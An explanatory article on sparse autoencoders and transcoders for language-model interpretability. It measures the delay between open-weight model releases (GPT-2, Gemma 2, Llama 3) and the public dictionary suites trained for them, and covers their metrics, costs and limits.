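# The delay between open-weight language model releases and public sparse autoencoder and transcoder suites

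## What feature dictionaries are and how the delay is counted

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters are millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand, so it is hard to tell from them alone how the model works. To look inside the model, researchers often also download a feature dictionary, a smaller network trained on the model's internal activity. It breaks this activity into many parts, in the hope that a person can name each one. The two common kinds are the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the transcoder.

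A dictionary fits only the model it was trained on, so when a developer releases a new open-weight model, interpretability researchers wait for the developer or someone else to train and publish a dictionary for it. This delay determines how recent a model they can study with these tools.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019, has about 120 million parameters, 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model from Google DeepMind, has 42 layers.

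Each layer contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer transforms each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write for layer $l$ as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big).$$

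An activation is the vector a model computes at one place for one token, such as the MLP output in layer 3 or the residual stream after layer 8. The residual stream is the running total of the token's embedding and the outputs of the layers so far.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tried reading activations one number at a time, or one neuron at a time inside the MLP, in 2022 and 2023. This works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they become active on unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many directions. The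 overlaps do limited harm because any given passage involves only a few concepts. If this explanation is right, interpreting activations means finding these directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it for an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers by an encoder and a decoder:

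$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers, most of them zero, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder multiplies each number by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Lieberum and colleagues call each of the $M$ learned units a latent and keep "feature" for the concept that a latent may or may not represent. Earlier papers used "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake "the SAE has a million latents" for "the model has a million concepts". The full set of latents in one SAE or transcoder is its dictionary, and a suite is a set of dictionaries for one model or model family that covers many or all layers.

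Training adjusts the weights to bring down a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. In the first SAEs for language models, $S$ was the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values, and $\sigma$ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the L1 penalty depends on the size of a latent's value as well as on whether it is active, it also shrinks all the values towards zero. Two later rules separate which latents are active from how strongly they are active.

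TopK keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted it for language models at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. TopK needs no penalty term because the number of active latents is fixed at $k$. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta$, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU with the L0 norm, the number of active latents, as the penalty $S$.

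A toy case shows the mechanics. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three latents with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, each of length 1. Let the encoder use the same three directions, leave out the bias terms, and give every latent the threshold 4.5. For the activation $(3,4)$ the encoder computes three products:

- first latent: $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 4 = 3$
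- second latent: $0 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 4$
- third latent: $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$

Only the third latent exceeds 4.5, so it fires with value 5. The decoder returns $5 \times (0.6,0.8) = (3,4)$, which is exactly the activation. TopK with $k=1$ gives the same answer. Plain ReLU would leave all three latents on and return $(6,8)$, twice the activation.

A second exact solution is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second. It uses two latents instead of one, and its L1 penalty is 7 instead of 5, so either penalty favours the single latent. Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so the preference for short descriptions comes entirely from the penalty.

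A dictionary can also have far fewer working latents than advertised, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in large SAEs trained without countermeasures. With their best countermeasures, 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

### The transcoder

An SAE describes an activation at one place. It gives no account of how the MLP turned its input into its output, since all the neurons still sit between the two. A transcoder is a similar network that takes the input of an MLP block and predicts that block's output through a few active latents. Dunefsky and colleagues write it, with $x$ now the MLP input, as

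$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and train it on

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1.$$

The only change from an SAE is the target: $\text{MLP}(x)$ stands where the SAE has $x$ itself.

Transcoders make connections between latents simple. The direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one, on the same token, is the earlier latent's value multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. If the earlier latent has value 5 and decoder direction $(0.6,0.8)$, and the later latent's encoder direction is $(1,0)$, the contribution is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$. Only the latent's value depends on the text, so a researcher can compute the dot product once from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same method to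 GPT-2 small's vocabulary to find which tokens would most strongly activate one transcoder latent, without running any text. The top tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the design with latents that write to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

### L0, FVU and delta loss

Three numbers describe how well a dictionary does its job.

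- L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Lower is sparser.
- The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the dictionary's mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error of a dummy that always answers with the average activation. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than the dummy.
- Delta loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. With a transcoder, the transcoder's output replaces that of the MLP.

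The toy dictionary can be tested on four activations, $(3,4)$, $(5,0)$, $(0,5)$ and $(0,1)$. It rebuilds the first three exactly, using one latent each. No latent reaches 4.5 on the last, so the output is $(0,0)$ and the squared error is 1. L0 is therefore $3/4 = 0.75$. Always guessing the average activation, $(2,2.5)$, gives a total squared error of 35, so FVU is $1/35$, or about 3%.

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) describes SAEs trained on the residual stream at each of GPT2-Small's 12 layers. It lists the share of variance explained and the loss after replacement, so FVU and delta loss can be calculated by subtraction.

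| Layer | L0 | FVU | Loss with the SAE in place | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 0.9% | 3.32 | about 0.02 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 5.1% | 3.45 | about 0.15 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 8.0% | 3.45 | about 0.15 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 8.9% | 3.52 | about 0.22 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 6.7% | 3.57 | about 0.27 |

Bloom gives the unmodified model's loss only as 3.3, so the last column could be off by up to 0.05. Even so, the SAE at layer 11 has a lower FVU than the one at layer 9 but does more damage to the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues found a related mismatch in Gemma 2, where FVU was about the same wherever they placed the SAE, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream than on the output of a single sublayer. They guess that this is because every later layer depends on the residual stream, while one sublayer contributes only a small part of it. Delta losses are comparable only between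 dictionaries placed at the same kind of location in the model.

A dictionary's score also depends on the scale. Some papers report how much of the loss a dictionary "recovers" compared with a model in which zeros replace the activation. This baseline is so poor that almost any dictionary scores well against it. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on this scale, but Gao and colleagues calculated that a model with the same loss would have needed 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

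A good trade-off between L0 and FVU doesn't establish that an SAE is good either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly at an L0 of 1 by giving every possible activation its own latent, yet contain no structure. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of quality, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues repeated the sentence almost word for word in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

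### What starts the clock and what stops it

The release delay is the number of days from a model's first public weights to the first public weights of a dictionary for that same model. A paper, blog post or online demo does not count as a dictionary release. A paper, for example, does not let readers run new text through the dictionary. The delay is undefined for GPT-4 because its weights are not open, although OpenAI let the public browse latents from its GPT-4 dictionary.

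The delay is counted separately for each model size. Models of different sizes usually have activations of different lengths, so a dictionary for one cannot take another's activations as input. Larger models also tend to have dictionaries for fewer layers. Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer of the 2B and 9B base models of Gemma 2, but for only three layers of the 27B.

The delay is also counted separately for base and instruction-tuned versions, though the case for this is less clear-cut. A base model has only learned to predict text, and its developer then trains it further to follow requests. This doesn't change the length of the activations, so a base-model dictionary will run on the instruction-tuned model and may even work well. When Lieberum and colleagues put base-model SAEs into the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the loss went up by almost as little as with SAEs trained on that version,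 though the gap in FVU was wider. They tentatively suggest that instruction tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones, which matter little for predicting the next token. Someone who studies refusals or flattery may want those chat-specific features, so a base-model dictionary counts as a stopgap and does not end the delay for the instruction-tuned model.

The delay before a single-layer release is counted separately from the delay before a full suite, because the two support different kinds of analysis. A dictionary for one layer lets a researcher list the features active at that layer. Tracing a computation from layer to layer requires dictionaries for every layer, which may be released much later or never.

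The last distinction is between developer-made and third-party suites. A developer can train the dictionaries before it releases the model, so its delay can in principle be zero. Third parties can start only once the weights are released. A short delay is therefore a sign of fast work only for third-party suites, since a developer can achieve one by planning ahead.

### Why delays before 2024 mean little

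A 2018 method applied sparse coding to language data to produce sparse sentence embeddings. SAEs on the activations of a language model date from 2023. Cunningham and four co-authors published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, and Anthropic's first large study followed later that year. Both studies used small models.

The delay for GPT-2 depends on which SAE suite marks its end. Bloom's 12 SAEs, with about 25,000 latents each, became public on 2 February 2024, about five years after the model. They are probably not the first. The model-sharing site Hugging Face also hosts an undated set, *gpt2 small sparse autoencoders*, for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing published dictionaries latent by latent, lists SAEs for GPT-2 small's attention layers under March 2024 and a set from Apollo Research,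 an AI safety organisation, under May. OpenAI, the model's developer, announced its own suite in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) on 6 June, 125 days after Bloom's.

The delay for GPT-2 was five years because, for most of that time, the method for training SAEs did not exist. Training was quick once it did. Bloom reports that a 25,000-latent SAE took about three hours to train, and that a larger one, trained with an older recipe, had taken 20 hours and perhaps $10 of rented computing. Delays for other models released before late 2023 also partly reflect the wait for a method. The delay indicates much about how much effort a dictionary takes, and who was willing to make one, only for models released from 2024 onwards.

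### A dictionary, a measurement, a tested explanation

The publication of weights is the easiest milestone to put a date on, but also the weakest. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that finding features at one point in a model is "only one step towards interpreting the model". It helps to separate three stages, because years can pass between them.

At the first stage a dictionary exists and people can download it.

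At the second stage, somebody has measured the dictionary's quality using L0, FVU and delta loss, and usually some test of whether people can make sense of the latents. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, shuffled 50 transcoder latents with 50 SAE latents from the same layer of Pythia-410M, another small open model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. Judgements like these can make a dictionary look better than it is. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "the word stop" still got a high automated score. Bloom's February 2024 release was between the first two stages because it came with the measurements in the table above and a note that nobody had yet analysed the dictionaries extensively.

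At the third stage somebody has used the dictionary to explain a behaviour and has tested the explanation by changing the model's internals. The method of the change matters. Suppose the toy dictionary meets the activation $(4,4)$. The third latent fires at 5.6 and the reconstruction is $(3.36,4.48)$, which misses by $(0.64,-0.48)$. To switch the latent off, a researcher could swap in the edited reconstruction, $(0,0)$, but that throws away the missed part too, and any effect on the model would mix both losses. The cleaner edit subtracts only the latent's own contribution and leaves $(0.64,-0.48)$ in place. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write it as

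$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $D$ the decoder matrix, and $z$ and $z'$ the latents before and after the edit. The experiments in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) use this kind of subtraction at every layer of a GPT-2, a Gemma and a Llama model, so GPT-2 dictionaries were still in service in October 2026, more than two years after the first ones came out.

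A successful edit is evidence, but not proof, of how a model normally produces its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing one direction, but the edit worked through a route the model had not been using before.

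## Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind built Gemma 2 and also trained Gemma Scope, the main suite of dictionaries for it. Gemma 2 is a family of open-weight models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (some Google pages call the smallest one "2.6B"). According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), the 27B model learned from text in the usual way, while the 2B and 9B models learned by distillation, matching the probabilities that a larger model gave to each possible next token.

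### The dates

Google's release log, *Gemma releases*, dates the 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models to 27 June 2024 and both the 2B model and Gemma Scope to 31 July. The release delay was therefore 34 days for the two larger models and zero for the 2B. Two other Google posts are consistent with these dates. The launch post, *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers*, offered the two larger models for download and described the 2B as upcoming. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) announced the 2B model and Gemma Scope together on 31 July.

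The *Gemma 2 27B* entry in the model database of Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the release date as 24 June instead, which would make the delay for that size 37 days. Google's log is more direct evidence, and the three-day difference is minor.

| Gemma 2 model | Weights public | Gemma Scope public | Delay | Layers with SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31 July 2024 | 31 July 2024 | 0 days | all 26 |
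| 9B base | 27 June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | 34 days | all 42 |
| 27B base | 27 June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | 34 days | 3 of 46 |
| 9B instruction-tuned | 27 June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | 34 days | 3 of 42 |

The last two rows of the table are less certain than the others. In the announcement of 31 July, Lieberum and colleagues mention SAEs only for the 2B and 9B models. The weights are in nine repositories on Hugging Face, and Google's pages don't give a date for each. The table's dates are based on the assumption that all nine were uploaded at the same time.

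### Why the delay was so short

The delay for the 2B model was zero, which means the interpretability team had its weights before the public did. The model's design was settled by June at the latest, because the version of *Gemma 2* released that month already lists its 26 layers and 2,304-dimensional activations.

Google's *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit* described Gemma 2 as "still pretraining". According to Google's log, PaliGemma came out on 14 May, 78 days before Gemma Scope. If the remark applied to all three sizes of Gemma 2, the Gemma Scope team had at most about eleven weeks with the finished weights, though it may have practised on unfinished ones.

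An SAE can only learn features that appear in the text it trains on, so ideally that text resembles the model's own training data. Lieberum and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 models on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation. An outsider couldn't do this, because Google describes the Gemma 2 training data only in general terms, as mostly English text from web documents, code and science articles.

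Software probably helped too. The team already had code for training SAEs, and an internal tool called Mishax let them connect it to the newest Gemma models. The team released Mishax publicly with the suite.

### What is in the suite

Before Gemma Scope, researchers had mostly trained SAEs on larger models at a single layer, and some of the best-known work was on models with private weights. Lieberum and colleagues wanted SAEs at every layer for circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the model.

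They placed SAEs at three sites in each layer of the 2B and 9B base models:

- the attention output, with the outputs of all the attention heads joined into one vector
- the MLP output
- the residual stream after the MLP.

Every site in the 2B and 9B models has a small SAE with about 16,000 latents and a larger one, with 66,000 latents for the 2B and 131,000 for the 9B. A few residual-stream layers also have SAEs of other widths, up to about a million latents. The 27B model has residual-stream SAEs only after layers 10, 22 and 34, and the instruction-tuned 9B has them after layers 9, 20 and 31.

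Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million latents. Their coverage table supports both numbers, giving 431 SAEs and about 34 million latents when each combination of model, site, layer and width is counted once. Two thirds of the latents are in the 9B base model. There are surely far fewer distinct features, since the same feature can turn up at neighbouring layers and in SAEs of different widths. The team released several SAEs with different L0 values for each combination, over 2,000 in total.

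This release did not cover every layer of the 27B model, and Google's log, last updated in May 2026, lists no later additions for that model. By the definitions used here, the delay for a full 27B suite from the developer has no end date.

### Training the SAEs

The team ran each model on the text and saved the activations to disk. It left out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, and divided them by a fixed number so that their mean squared length was 1. Raw lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers, so each layer would otherwise have needed its own settings. The team then trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

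The thresholds in a JumpReLU SAE are hard to train. Training adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, but a small change to a threshold usually doesn't affect the loss. In the previous section's toy dictionary, the third latent had a value of 5 and a threshold of 4.5. Raising the threshold to 4.6 gives exactly the same output, so the slope of the loss with respect to that threshold is zero.

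Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, got round this by working with the average loss over many tokens, which does change smoothly. They estimate its slope for the threshold of latent $i$ from a batch of $N$ tokens as

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad I_i(x)=2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}).$$

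Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's value before the threshold applies, $\theta_i$ is the threshold and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. $K$ is 1 when $\pi_i$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and 0 otherwise, so only tokens on which the latent is close to its threshold contribute. $I_i$ measures how much the reconstruction error would increase if the latent switched off, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that switching it off would remove. If $I_i$ is larger than $\lambda$ on average over these tokens, training lowers the threshold, and otherwise it raises the threshold. Gemma Scope uses $\varepsilon = 0.001$ throughout. A much larger window biases the estimate, and a much smaller one leaves too few tokens to learn from.

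### What it cost

The disk space follows from a short formula. For $T$ tokens, activations of $d$ numbers and 32-bit precision, which takes 4 bytes per number,

$$\text{bytes per site} = T \times d \times 4.$$

The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers per token, so storing it for 8 billion tokens at 4 bytes each takes $8\times10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15\times10^{14}$ bytes. That is 104 tebibytes (1 TiB is $2^{40}$ bytes), close to the "about 100 TiB" that Lieberum and colleagues report for one site.

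The same calculation works for a whole model. The only complication is the attention site, where the vector's length is the number of heads times the size of each head.

| Model | Numbers per token and layer (attention + MLP + residual) | Layers | Storage for 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2,048 + 2,304 + 2,304 = 6,656 | 26 | 4.9 PiB |
| 9B | 4,096 + 3,584 + 3,584 = 11,264 | 42 | 13.4 PiB |
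| 27B, had the team covered it fully | 4,096 + 4,608 + 4,608 = 13,312 | 46 | 17.4 PiB |

A pebibyte (PiB) is 1,024 TiB. The activations for the 2B and 9B models together come to 18.4 PiB, 8% more than the roughly 17 PiB that Lieberum and colleagues give. Rounding explains some of the gap, but the cause of the rest is unclear. The SAEs with a million latents, the three 27B layers and some spare tokens brought the actual total to about 20 PiB.

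The 27B model may have thin coverage partly because covering it like the other two would have roughly doubled the storage (last row). This is a guess, since Lieberum and colleagues don't give a reason.

The Gemma Scope team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model once to regenerate them. The team also wanted to train many SAEs on the same activations with different sparsity penalties. Someone who knew all the settings in advance could feed activations straight into training without storing them.

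Reading the activations back from disk was also a bottleneck. One training step for an SAE with 131,000 latents used 4,096 activations and took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. For the 9B model's residual stream, that is 59 megabytes per step, or about 1.2 GiB per second, which is consistent with the team's statement that a single SAE needs more than 1 GiB/s. The team had several training jobs share one server, so that the server read each activation from disk once for all of them.

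Training one Gemma Scope SAE on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours at 45 milliseconds per step. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small took about three hours each on rented hardware, so a well-funded outsider could have trained a single Gemma Scope SAE. The expense came from training 2,000 of them. At a day each on eight chips, that would take 16,000 chip-days, or about a month on 500 chips. This estimate is rough because the many small SAEs needed less compute and the few very wide ones needed more.

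Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute for Gemma Scope at over 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In the announcement, they put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate the larger model's predictions for distillation. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token, these are about the same amount of compute. Gemma 2 9B has 9.2 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, so it took about $4.4\times10^{23}$ operations, 15% of which is $6.6\times10^{22}$. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it took about $3.2\times10^{23}$ operations, 20% of which is $6.3\times10^{22}$.

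### How well the SAEs reconstruct activations

Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens from the same distribution as the training text. FVU was similar across sites, but delta loss was higher on the residual stream. Quality varied smoothly across the layers of both models, with no range of layers standing out as poor.

Reconstruction error is less even within a passage, starting near zero and climbing steeply over the first few tokens. For attention SAEs it levels off after about 100 tokens, while for MLP SAEs it peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly. The team attributes this to attention operating mainly when there is plenty of earlier text to look back on, and to MLPs doing more local work, such as recognising short phrases.

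Delta loss also varied across subsets of The Pile, a public collection of text. It was lowest on computer-generated mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. Lieberum and colleagues think the mathematics was easy because it is so formulaic, and they attribute the Europarl result to the mostly English training text. If they are right, Gemma Scope captures how Gemma 2 handles French or Finnish less accurately than the average scores suggest, and some apparent oddities in the model could come from gaps in the dictionary.

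Wider SAEs reconstruct better at the same L0, but one problem is feature splitting, in which a latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specialised latents in a wide one. The extra latents may then represent finer versions of existing features, or frequent combinations of them, instead of new features. The team trained SAEs of several widths, from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, at one middle layer of each of the two smaller models so that others could study this.

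### Whether people can make sense of the latents

The human ratings in the Gemma Scope report come from *Jumping Ahead*. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took SAEs with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, at all three sites after layers 9, 20 and 31. They compared JumpReLU, TopK and the older Gated SAE at three levels of sparsity each, for a total of 81 SAEs. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE without knowing the SAE's design, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent mostly represented a single thing. The three designs scored about the same.

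This is good evidence that JumpReLU doesn't achieve its better reconstruction by making latents harder to interpret. It is much weaker evidence about Gemma Scope as a whole, because only 135 of the 405 ratings were of JumpReLU latents, all from one model and one width, and the suite has about 34 million latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a much larger automated test on 1,000 latents in each of 154 SAEs. For each latent, Gemini Flash, a Google language model, read passages on which the latent was active and wrote an explanation of it. The model then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Scores varied much more within each SAE design than between designs.

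The scores are hard to take at face value for two reasons. The model predicted activity on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, so a description that fits only those passages can still score well. An SAE with random weights also scored clearly above zero, though much worse than the trained ones, so part of the score does not depend on what an SAE has learned. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how well either kind of rating predicts whether an SAE will be useful for a real task.

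### From the base model to the chat model

Gemma Scope was mainly a suite for base models, so its value for studying chatbots depends on whether its SAEs also work on chat models. Before its release, the evidence was mixed. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base-model SAEs from a middle layer worked almost as well as chat-model SAEs in the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They did not work in the chat version of Gemma 1 2B, which was a reason to doubt that they would in Gemma 2. The researchers looked for the cause in the difference in weights between the base and chat versions. A later test, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also concluded that transfer depends on the model and on how its developer fine-tuned it.

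Base-model SAEs transferred better to instruction-tuned models with Gemma 2. Lieberum and colleagues had the instruction-tuned 9B model write 1,024 responses to prompts from Google's fine-tuning data, then measured how much the loss rose when they inserted the SAEs. The base-model SAEs did nearly as well as those trained on the instruction-tuned model. Base-model SAEs also left little variance unexplained on the instruction-tuned 2B model, which has no SAEs of its own in the suite.

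However, the comparison is limited because the SAEs for the instruction-tuned model weren't trained on conversations. The team trained them on activations from the same pretraining documents as before, with the markers for a user's message added in front and the markers for a model's reply added at the end. The base-model SAEs were therefore compared with SAEs trained on hardly any chat. The gap might have been wider with SAEs trained on real conversations, and Lieberum and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on chat data as future work.

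On the users' prompts, a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the loss below that of the untouched model. The team attributes this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to write good replies but not to stay good at predicting what users type. An SAE's reconstruction can't be more accurate than the original activation, so delta loss is a poor measure of SAE quality on user prompts. The successor suite for Gemma 3 puts more weight on chat models and pairs every base-model SAE with a fine-tuned version, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

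### The transcoders

Gemma Scope also contains one set of transcoders, for the MLPs of the 2B base model. Dunefsky and colleagues had found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in GPT-2 small. In Gemma 2 2B, however, Lieberum and colleagues found that, at the same L0, replacing an MLP with a transcoder worsened the model's predictions more than replacing the MLP's output with an SAE reconstruction.

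*Gemma Scope* offers several explanations for why its transcoder results differ from those of Dunefsky and colleagues, and doesn't choose between them. Transcoders may work badly on larger or more modern models. Gemma 2, unlike GPT-2, has gated MLPs, in which one set of values multiplies another. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders. One of the two groups may have a bug in its code. Or the training recipes may differ too much for the results to be comparable, since Dunefsky and colleagues used none of the newer methods for preventing dead latents.

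The loss figures also don't measure the main advantage of transcoders, which is that connections between features can be read from the weights. A researcher tracing a computation might accept a somewhat worse reconstruction to get this.

### What Lieberum and colleagues left open

Their report ends with a list of problems for others to work on. Some are practical, such as whether SAEs can detect jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) better than simpler methods. Others are about how models work internally, such as what algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses for addition, or what happens inside a model when it reasons step by step.

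The most basic question is "Do SAEs really find the 'true' concepts in a model?" In the toy example, suppose that a model really used two separate concepts, with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and that they often appeared together with strengths 3 and 4. The sparsity penalty would still favour the single direction $(0.6,0.8)$, and a rater might well find a sensible name for the combined latent even though the model has no such concept. Researchers had already seen SAEs combine concepts this way in small artificial models, and Lieberum and colleagues ask whether it happens in real ones and how to prevent it.

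They also ask how much an SAE misses, since wider SAEs pick up features that narrower ones lack, and whether all features are directions. An SAE can only add up directions, so a feature with some other shape would end up in the reconstruction error or be split among latents that mean little on their own.

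## The Llama 3 family, Llama Scope and the third-party dictionaries

Meta released its Llama 3 models in four rounds during 2024. Llama 3 came out on 18 April in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 added a 405-billion-parameter model on 23 July. Llama 3.2 followed on 25 September and included two small text models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.3, a single instruction-tuned model with 70 billion parameters, came out on 6 December.

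Google trained the main dictionaries for Gemma 2 itself, but Meta seems to have published none for Llama. The October 2026 list of releases on Neuronpedia credits its Llama dictionaries to the non-profit EleutherAI, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, the interpretability company Goodfire, and individual researchers. The list is incomplete. For example, it has no dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B, although several exist. It could also be missing a suite from Meta, but one from the model's developer would be hard to overlook.

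### The dates

EleutherAI was the first of the three to release SAEs. The file history of *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* (2024) goes back to 9 July 2024, 82 days after Llama 3 8B came out. The oldest entry only renames the layers, so the SAEs were already there and the true delay could be shorter.

EleutherAI was faster with Llama 3.1 8B. On 27 September 2024, the page for its *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* showed the upload as "about 2 months ago", which puts it in late July or August, a few weeks at most after the model's release. The upload covered only the MLPs in layers 23 and 29.

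A full suite took longer. OpenMOSS announced Llama Scope on 27 October 2024, 96 days after Llama 3.1. An announcement alone doesn't count as a release, but this one included a download address, and the history of the *Llama-Scope* page on Hugging Face starts in about October 2024. That page describes the SAEs but doesn't contain them, so the exact upload date is uncertain.

Goodfire published one SAE each for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 10 January 2025, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Both models are instruction-tuned.

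| Model | Weights public | Dictionary public | Delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18 April 2024 | EleutherAI, by 9 July 2024 | at most 82 days | residual stream |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 23 July 2024 | EleutherAI, July or August 2024 | a few weeks | MLPs of 2 layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 23 July 2024 | Llama Scope, 27 October 2024 | about 96 days | all 32 layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23 July 2024 | Goodfire, 10 January 2025 | 171 days | 1 of 32 layers |
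| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 6 December 2024 | Goodfire, 10 January 2025 | 35 days | 1 of 80 layers |

Llama 3.3, the largest model in the table, has one of the shortest delays. Goodfire trained a single SAE for it and says it used broadly the same method as for smaller models, so the method was ready when Llama 3.3 was released. The number of layers covered seems to have affected the delay more than the size of the model.

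### EleutherAI's early releases

EleutherAI trained its first set of SAEs on the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, using text from RedPajama, a public dataset modeled on the training data of the first Llama. The "32x" in the set's name means that each SAE has 32 latents for every number in the activation. Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so each SAE has 131,072 latents, as many as the larger Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B.

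The group's training software used TopK and computed activations on the fly instead of saving them to disk. Saving the activations for the 8.5 billion tokens that EleutherAI used for its next set would have taken about 127 TiB per layer, by the storage formula in the previous section. Few groups outside the large companies could store that for a whole model. With this method, however, every further training run has to compute the activations again, which makes it slow to try different settings.

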